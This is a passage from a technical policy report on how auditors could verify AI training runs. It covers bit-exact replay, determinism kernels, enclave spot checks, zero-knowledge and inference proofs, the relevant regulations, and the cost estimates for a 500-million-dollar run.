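| Secure room at the developer's site | The auditor, under supervision | Run-to-run | The developer controls the machines |
| Neutral facility | The auditor and the facility's staff | Layout invariance, and cross-hardware if the chips differ | Weights leave the developer, and one building holds many secrets |

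The secure room looks like the most workable choice for a commercial audit, and it requires the least from determinism libraries. But rival governments probably wouldn't trust a room that the other side ran.

### What a passed replay leaves open

If the bits match, the auditor knows that the declared code and data turned one recorded state into the next. Only an unbroken chain of such checks would show that the declared procedure produced the final weights. Xia and colleagues caution that a valid hash does not certify the history before a checkpoint, so a replay that starts at step 43,700 does not verify any earlier step.

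A training run on harmful data can be reproduced as faithfully as any other, so a successful replay doesn't show that the data are safe. Somebody still has to read or search the data, and an auditor with 0.3 per cent of the text can't do that thoroughly.

A successful replay also can't rule out undeclared runs. The developer could have trained a second model on the same machines a month later, or in another country. An undeclared run can also contribute to the declared one. If a secret model generated part of the training text, the developer can list that text as ordinary data and every step will replay correctly.

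Finally, the company may not be serving the model that passed the audit. It could fine-tune the weights again afterward or send customers' questions to a different model. An auditor needs separate evidence of which model the company is serving, and cryptographers have made more progress on proving that than on proving how a model was trained.

### What the rules ask of auditors

None of the main current rules appears to oblige a developer to let anyone repeat its training.

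Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

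The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for its safety framework. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it has to cover several areas, including risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and outside evaluations. An auditor would mostly read policies and records.

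However, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to remove certain biology texts before training. An auditor could argue that it needs training records to check this promise, and a replay would show whether the developer trained on the filtered data. The Act leaves room for this argument, but a developer can avoid it by promising less in its framework.

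The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from developers. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints or repeated training. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than about 10^25 operations, but developers report their own compute.

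The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the companies are policing themselves. In the same month, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Neither pledge mentions replay, but an evaluator already working inside the company would be well placed to carry out a replay in a secure room.

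These rules were written for a situation where nobody could routinely repeat a large training run. A regulator that wanted replays would have to require the records needed for them before training began.

### Checking inside a locked part of the processor

Many processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the rest of the machine can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor also signs a statement of which program it ran, and an outsider can verify the signature. An enclave could hold both the developer's weights and the auditor's checking program, and release only the verdict.

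Enclaves are too small and slow to run all the training inside them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small image model, and training took about 31 times as long. Large language models didn't fit into the enclave's memory.

Their own system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary GPUs and uses the enclave only for spot checks. They designed it for customers who fine-tune a closed model through a provider. It works as follows:

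1. The provider divides the run into a grid, with groups of layers along one side and groups of steps along the other. One cell might cover four layers for 16 steps.
2. During training, the provider saves and hashes the numbers that cross the edges of each cell. These are the values and gradients passing between groups of layers, and the weights and optimizer values at the start and end of each group of steps.
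3. The customer receives the hashes and later names a cell to check.
4. An enclave on the provider's CPU loads that cell alone, confirms the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The customer learns only whether they agree.

The output of one group of layers is the input of the next, so the separate checks can be combined, and no enclave has to hold the whole model.

Fine-tuning language models with 8 and 14 billion weights took 11 to 36 per cent longer with the system than without it. Larger cells lowered the overhead because the GPUs had fewer edges to hash. In the least demanding configuration for the 14-billion-weight model, the provider stored 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 8.7 terabytes for 100,000 examples. Checking one cell in the enclave took about two minutes, roughly as long as the GPUs took to train on all 2,048 examples,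 but several enclaves can work at once and they don't use GPUs.

The CPU in the enclave rounds differently from the GPU that did the training, so AFTUNE accepts small differences, which brings back the difficulties of a tolerance check. Jin and colleagues judged the errors acceptable when they checked BF16 training, but when they checked BF16 inference, the errors were large enough for an attacker to exploit. With 32-bit numbers the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. A simulator such as Hawkeye, which reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU, might let the enclave compare results bit for bit instead, but the checks would be even slower.

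AFTUNE also needs exact arithmetic when the provider saves storage by keeping only some of the checkpoints. The provider then has to rebuild the others by repeating steps, and each rebuilt checkpoint must match its original hash, so the provider's own cluster needs run-to-run determinism. Jin and colleagues isolate any layers that have no deterministic version and save those at every boundary.

The great advantage over replay by an outside auditor is that nobody outside the company sees the weights. But the auditor must trust the chip maker and the enclave, which sits in a building that the audited company controls. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on enclaves out of scope. That is reasonable for a customer worried about a careless contractor, but much less so for a treaty between countries whose intelligence agencies could spend years attacking one type of chip.

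### Proving a training step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The developer runs a proof program that turns the calculation into a long list of small equations, called constraints, and produces a short file showing that the calculation satisfied them all.

The difficulty is the size of the list. Proof systems work with exact whole-number arithmetic, so rounding a floating-point result has to be spelled out in constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a single multiplication and addition in BF16 needs about 90. Earlier systems avoided this by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, and they were still slow:

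- ZKML proved inference for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights in about an hour.
- zkLLM proved a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes.
- VeriLoRA proved one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model, including the backward pass, in about 250 seconds.
- zkDL proved full training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights.

At VeriLoRA's speed, one GPU would need almost three days to prove a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving would add about 500,000 times the work of training. At that rate, a run that took one day would take well over a thousand years to prove on the same hardware.

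Their own design avoids most of this work because the developer reruns a challenged step on its GPUs and the proof program checks only samples of the arithmetic. For each matrix multiplication, it recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 are correct is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the sample will miss the error more than 99 per cent of the time, whereas exact replay of the step would catch it.

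The design also relies on bit-exact reruns. The estimate that determinism adds 1.6 to 8.2 per cent overhead comes from a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, split in a way that avoids the hardest sums. With tensor parallelism, the fast method for combining results inside a machine is not repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes, and the repeatable settings cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom kernel to fix this, but until someone writes it, the overhead for many large runs would be well above their estimate.

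Under this design, the auditor would learn the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not its architecture, weights or training data. The design would also allow some checks that replay can't provide. Each proof could carry a running total of the computing used so far and fail if the total passed a declared limit. The developer could also prove that a public classifier had flagged less than an agreed share of a random sample of the data as dangerous, without anyone reading the sample. But because the classifier is public, a dishonest developer could rewrite dangerous text until the classifier no longer flagged it.

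Like replay, the proofs would not detect undeclared runs. The first version also does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, and most leading models probably involve at least one of these.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a model with a million weights or more, and that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol. They presumably mean a proof in floating-point arithmetic, since they also credit zkDL with proving the training of much larger networks in fixed-point numbers.

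### FlashProve and the proof of a single reply

Proofs of inference have improved much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. It does not cover training.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

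- One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.
- The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in vLLM, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

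The baseline for the last figure is the time vLLM takes to process prompts. Generating a reply takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that mostly generates text.

That is still a large overhead, but earlier systems were far slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's report gives a time of 14.3 hours for one of them, VerInf, on 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

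FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, whereas companies normally serve models in floating-point formats and draw tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the whole-number model, and none matched it at every position. To prove its replies, a provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number model or use a looser check that allows some deviations and guarantees less.

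Requests also can't exceed 1,024 tokens, the model must be a mixture of experts, and the proof hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have removed the exactness problem. The system is meant to prove replies from ordinary serving in BF16, 8-bit or 4-bit formats, with random sampling and normal batching. The largest complete proof was for a model with 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song lists parts of the secrecy guarantee as unfinished. This is one person's preprint, so the claim needs independent testing. If it is correct, a provider could prove its replies without changing how it serves the model.

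Extending FlashProve to training would be hard. The weights of a deployed model stay fixed, so Anthropic can spread the 39 minutes of preparation over millions of requests, but in training the weights change at every step. The proof would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimizer. Even if proving a training step took only 72 times as long as running it, which is optimistic, proving a 1 per cent sample would take 72 per cent as much GPU time as the whole run, compared with about 1 per cent for replaying the sample.

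Proofs of inference are more useful alongside replay. An auditor could replay part of the training, take the hash of the final weights, and later use proofs to confirm that customers receive replies generated with those weights. Participants at a verification workshop paid considerable attention to this kind of check, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that such proofs could also help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop AI. The proofs could show which approved model a company was serving, but not whether it was training another one.

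### Which alternatives still need exact arithmetic

| Method | What it checks | Need for exact arithmetic | Largest demonstration | Overhead and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | Sampled parts of fine-tuning, or replies | Only for rebuilding checkpoints | 14 billion weights | 11 to 36% over ordinary fine-tuning, for 8 to 14 billion weights |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Yes, in fixed-point numbers | 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | About 250 seconds of proving per step |
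| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled pretraining steps | Yes, on the developer's own cluster | Not built | Estimated 2 to 10% of the cost of training |
| FlashProve | Single replies | Yes, in whole numbers | 400 billion weights | About 72 times vLLM's GPU time |
| FlashProve-Next | Single replies | No, according to Song | 0.6 billion weights | Not reported |

Better determinism libraries would therefore help most of the alternatives as well as replay. AFTUNE could run without them if the provider stored every checkpoint, and FlashProve-Next might not need them at all. However, no one has yet applied either to a large pretraining run.

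Researchers could test whether zero-knowledge proofs have a realistic chance of replacing replay by trying to prove one complete BF16 training step, including the backward pass, for a model with more than a million weights. In the meantime, a leading developer could let outsiders replay a few steps of a closed model's training in a secure room and publish a list of everything they had to see.

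## What would have to be built, and who would pay

Most of what an auditor needs already exists in some form, but different companies own the pieces and built many of them for other purposes. The most useful investment would be a public set of kernels that give identical results on any maker's chips, because it would let the most people check a run. An auditor who can work on the developer's own machines could do without these kernels but would still need nearly everything else.

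### A public definition of the right answer

RepOps, the library behind Open-1B, gives identical results on an unusually wide range of hardware, but it belongs to Gensyn. Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* describes a related package for running finished models with the same family of kernels. The package's scripts are open source, but it also includes proprietary components, which users download from Gensyn's servers under a licence. Anyone who relies on such a package years later will need the company to still offer the downloads.

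A public specification that anyone can implement is still missing, along with slow but readable reference kernels to test against. If the specification fixes the order of addition, it has to state for every kernel where the sums split and when the hardware rounds. If it requires exact sums instead, it can be much shorter, because a sum has only one correctly rounded value. Rhyner and colleagues define the result of a 4-bit matrix multiplication almost in one line: add up the products exactly, then round once to 32 bits.

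The specification would have to cover details as small as the order of rounding. When a program needs the result in BF16, CertiSum rounds to 32 bits first and then to BF16, which can give a different answer from rounding straight to BF16. In decimals, rounding 1.4996 to three digits and then to one gives 1.50 and then 2, but rounding it straight to one digit gives 1. The specification would also have to cover which numbers share a scale, how to calculate functions such as exponentials, and how to draw random numbers.

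The Open Compute Project, the industry body that publishes the MXFP4 specification, would be a natural place for this work. The specification lets each chip maker decide how to round, but an optional stricter version could require the correctly rounded result. Chip makers could still compete on speed. Rhyner and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and NVIDIA have shown that fast kernels can meet such a definition. Their method replaces a framework's operations for matrix multiplication, attention, gradient sums and the final step that applies an update. PyTorch already allows such replacements, so nobody would have to rewrite it.

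### Newer models and smaller number formats

Open-1B sends every token through the whole network, whereas many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Gensyn already has reproducible kernels for running the expert layers, several newer kinds of attention, and stochastic rounding. Training would also need an exact backward pass for each. Gensyn's experimental kernels for running models in smaller number formats work only on the H100.

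Number formats also keep changing. Rhyner and colleagues have good reason to expect their approach to carry over to NVIDIA's 4-bit format. In that format, each block's scale is a small whole number times a power of two, and the program can apply the table-wide scale once, after the exact sum.

BF16 is the biggest gap, since many developers still train in it. Rhyner and colleagues list FoldAttention, a 2026 method that makes BF16 attention repeatable in the forward and backward passes with almost no slowdown. But it covers only attention and doesn't address differences between chip makers.

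Chip makers are the obvious builders because they already write fast kernels for every new format. But they have less reason to make those kernels produce the same results as a competitor's.

### Data order and sums across GPUs

Keeping the data in the same order on any number of GPUs is close to solved, and Open-1B's public training code and TorchTitan both have working versions. In practice, the GPUs should also share the work evenly. Each step in Open-1B's main phase consists of 288 small batches, which divide equally among 48, 72 or 96 GPUs but not 64. A developer that expects an audit should pick a number of small batches per step that has many divisors.

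The collectives need more work. Donaghy and colleagues used PyTorch's interface for custom collectives to replace the sums inside each machine, so other developers could do the same without changing PyTorch. An open version would have to stay fast on thousands of GPUs and cover the sums that tensor parallelism splits. NVIDIA, which already maintains NCCL, and the PyTorch project are best placed to write it.

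### Hashing on the GPU

Gensyn's hashing took about 6 seconds per step, and this didn't shrink as Gensyn added machines, so hashing grew from 4.9 per cent of the step time on one machine to 21.4 per cent on six. This would be a serious overhead for a developer that uses a very large cluster to keep its steps short.

Besides the move to the GPU that Gensyn already plans, a public library would need a fixed format for the hashes. The library could split every table of weights into blocks of a standard size, hash each block, and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. An auditor with eight GPUs could then compute the same hash as a developer with ten thousand. This is a small project compared with a complete set of kernels, and a university group could take it on.

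### Software that still runs years later

Hatta's list of what determines a trained model includes code and data, but also the compiler version, the microcode inside the GPU and how the cluster scheduled its work. A container image preserves only part of this, and the auditor also needs a GPU that can run the old driver and firmware.

An archive for audits would therefore have to keep some old machines as well as old files. A few dozen GPUs of each type might be enough to check sampled steps of a modest model. Cloud companies already rent out GPUs that are several generations old, so they could keep these machines for a fee. A national laboratory could keep the files if the chip makers' licences allow it to copy closed libraries. Debian, Tails and NixOS, whose reproducible builds Hatta takes as a model, have years of relevant experience.

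### Tests for every release

A few lines of code can reproduce the wrong results that Niimi found on Apple computers, but their appearance depends on the size of the tables, their layout in memory and the version of the library. The wrong results repeat exactly, so running the code twice would not reveal them. A test has to compare the output with known correct answers, including some for very large inputs.

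Kernel tests currently have to allow for small differences, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that such tests could accept many incorrect kernels. An exact specification would give every test a single right answer.

The makers of PyTorch, ROCm (AMD's GPU software) and similar packages could run a public collection of these tests before each release and publish the results. NIST, the US standards agency, already provides such test cases for cryptographic software, and it or a similar body could maintain the collection. The tests would also help the software makers with regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything), which AMD gives as one reason for its deterministic mode.

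### Storage, computers and people

Storing the 12 petabytes of checkpoints for a trillion-weight model would cost 240,000 dollars a month, assuming a price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month. That is little compared with the cost of training such a model. The developer would pay for the storage because the checkpoints would stay on its site.

An auditor may need more GPU memory than consumer graphics cards have, even for a small job. When Xia and colleagues audited the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model, their program used up to 72 gigabytes.

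The auditor also needs staff who understand GPU kernels, floating-point arithmetic and model-weight security. Most people with that experience probably work for chip makers or AI developers. An audit firm could hire them, but it would have to pay similar salaries and keep them from auditing their former employers. A public institute would find the salaries harder to match.

### What developers already pay for

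Developers will pay for determinism when it helps them find faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which covers Meta's move to training on chips from two makers, describes how Meta uses determinism this way on its AMD GPUs. Meta replays training steps and compares checksums to find steps whose results don't repeat. The GPUs in a suspect server then compare results, and Meta removes the server if one GPU's result differs from all the others. When Meta tests new servers this way, it finds more than twice as much silent data corruption as the chip maker's own tool.

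Meta accepts looser agreement between AMD and NVIDIA chips. It has trained tens of models on both and counts the results as equivalent if the training losses differ by no more than 0.3 per cent. This is good enough for a company that wants to move work between suppliers, and exact agreement would add cost without much benefit.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, gives another example of developers adding such tools out of self-interest. They added hash checks to catch faulty GPUs. One faulty machine had already been used in earlier runs, where the symptoms were too subtle to notice. The checks also exposed software bugs, including copies of the model that had drifted apart. Some kernels were not repeatable when the developers used Muon, an optimizer that does many more matrix multiplications than AdamW, so they switched those kernels to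 deterministic algorithms.

Both companies did this without being told to, and their work covers part of what an auditor needs. The table lists the developer's own reasons for doing it separately from the extra work that only an audit requires.

| Investment | Developer's own reason to pay | What only an audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and reference kernels | Weak, unless it uses several makers' chips | Identical bits on any maker's chips |
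| Newer models and formats | Repeatable kernels for debugging | Kernels that agree across makers |
| Data order and collectives | Restarting on fewer GPUs after a failure | Replay on a much smaller cluster |
| Hashing | Finding faulty GPUs | Cryptographic hashes, published during the run |
| Archived software | Reproducing a recent bug | Drivers, firmware and machines kept for years |
| Release tests | Catching faulty kernels | Public tests with public results |
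| Checkpoints | Recovering from a crash | Hundreds of copies kept until the audit ends |
| Auditor's computers and staff | None | All of it |

An audit requirement would make the developer pay for most of the items in the last column. Illinois already makes large developers hire their own auditors, and a rule requiring replays could also make them keep the records and pay for the computing. The developer should pay these costs because they grow with the size of its training run. However, an auditor who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator might prefer to collect a levy and choose the auditor itself.

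Everyone could use the specification, the reference kernels and the public tests, whoever had paid for them, so no single developer would gain enough to fund them alone. That makes them good candidates for public grants or a fund shared by the industry. Existing standards for openness don't create much demand for them either. The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative in 2024, requires enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" system. As Hatta explains, this doesn't mean that anyone has to be able to rebuild the same weights.

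Public funders could also afford useful experiments. Training Open-1B took about 34,000 GPU-hours, including interruptions, which would cost about $100,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. A grant several times that size could pay an independent group to build open kernels for a similar model and replay its training on other chips, although the engineers' salaries would cost more than the GPUs.

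### A run that costs 500 million dollars

Suppose a developer spends 500 million dollars on computing for one training run. The published overheads would translate into the following amounts.

| Choice | Rate | Extra cost | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training on one type of hardware | 2% | 10 million dollars | NVIDIA's figure for its own software, in 8-bit and 4-bit formats |
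| Exact results across chip makers, with CertiSum | 12 to 60% | 60 to 300 million | Models of 8 to 14 billion weights on up to four AMD GPUs, compared with inexact 4-bit training |
| Exact results across hardware, with Open-1B's method | 5.2 times the running time | 2.1 billion | A 1.61-billion-weight model on 48 NVIDIA GPUs, compared with ordinary BF16 training |
| Repeating 1% of the steps on the same hardware | 1% | 5 million | Simple proportion |

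These rates come from small tests with different baselines, so the dollar amounts show only the rough scale. Nobody has measured the cross-hardware methods on a run of this size. The figure for Open-1B also leaves out hashing. Including it would raise the extra cost to about 2.85 billion dollars at the rate Gensyn measured.

Exact kernels, which work on any chip, slow down every training step, while the auditor repeats only a sample of the steps. For a single audit, it is therefore much cheaper to rent the original type of GPU for the replay than to train the whole model with exact kernels. Deterministic training and a 1 per cent replay would together add about 15 million dollars, or 3 per cent of the budget. Cross-vendor arithmetic makes more sense if the original hardware may be unavailable or if the parties don't trust the same chip maker.

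If CertiSum's speeds on larger inputs held at scale, a developer that would have spent $500 million on BF16 training could switch to exact 4-bit training and spend $405 million to $500 million instead.

The 5 million dollars covers replaying whole stretches between checkpoints. Sampling 1,000 separate steps out of 100,000 is harder to evade, but the developer would also have to rerun the steps leading from the previous checkpoint to each sampled step. That would add about 180 million dollars with a checkpoint every 100 steps, or 22 million with one every ten.

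For a trillion-weight model, storing the more frequent checkpoints would cost 29 million dollars a year at the price assumed earlier, or about 3 million if the developer sealed the run in ten stages. With staged sealing, a well-designed audit of separate steps might cost about 40 million dollars before salaries, or 8 per cent of the cost of the run. That total includes 10 million for deterministic training, 5 million for the auditor's replay and 22 million for the lead-in steps.

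Faster kernels would be a good investment at these prices. Twenty engineers working on exact kernels for two years, at a full cost of 500,000 dollars each per year, would cost 20 million dollars. If they reduced the overhead of cross-vendor arithmetic from 60 to 12 per cent, they would save 240 million dollars on a single run of this size. But a developer would fund this work only if it had to train exactly, which depends on the audit requirement.

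### The maintenance objection

Critics say that training software changes too fast for anyone to keep it exact. Megatron Core went from version 0.7 in July 2024 to version 0.11 in May 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Megatron LM*. New GPUs and number formats bring new kernels, which developers adopt because they are faster. A team that maintained exact kernels would always be covering last year's models.

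Gensyn's experience supports the critics. Its package for running models exists to make results reproducible, and it issues receipts that let other people check them. Gensyn warns that some receipts from earlier versions may not reproduce with version 0.8.0. The version before 0.8.0 had moved to newer releases of PyTorch and Transformers, a widely used library of models, and had added kernels for several new model designs. If a company that sells reproducibility can't keep old results valid through its own updates, a general-purpose framework is unlikely to do better.

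The simplest approach is to freeze the software for each audited run and keep updating everything else. A user should still be able to reproduce a receipt from an old version of Gensyn's package by running that version, as long as it remains available.

Freezing the software can be expensive when a run lasts for months. If a new kernel made training 5 per cent faster halfway through the 500-million-dollar run, refusing to install it would cost the developer about 12 million dollars. Installing the kernel and archiving both versions would cost far less, and the developer can handle urgent bug fixes the same way.

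Exact sums are a more ambitious answer, because every exact kernel gives the same result. An engineer can switch to a faster exact kernel, and old records stay valid.

However, this protects only against changes to the way a kernel calculates a defined result. A new number format or type of layer changes the definition itself. Any improvement to CertiSum's rules for grouping numbers, or for ignoring keys with negligible weight in attention, would also change the results. The public specification would therefore need version numbers, and each audit record would have to include the version the run used.

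The objection is strongest against a promise that every new release will reproduce every old result. An audit instead needs someone to keep the old version working for as long as the training run may be audited. A developer has little reason to do so unless a contract or a regulator sets that period in advance.
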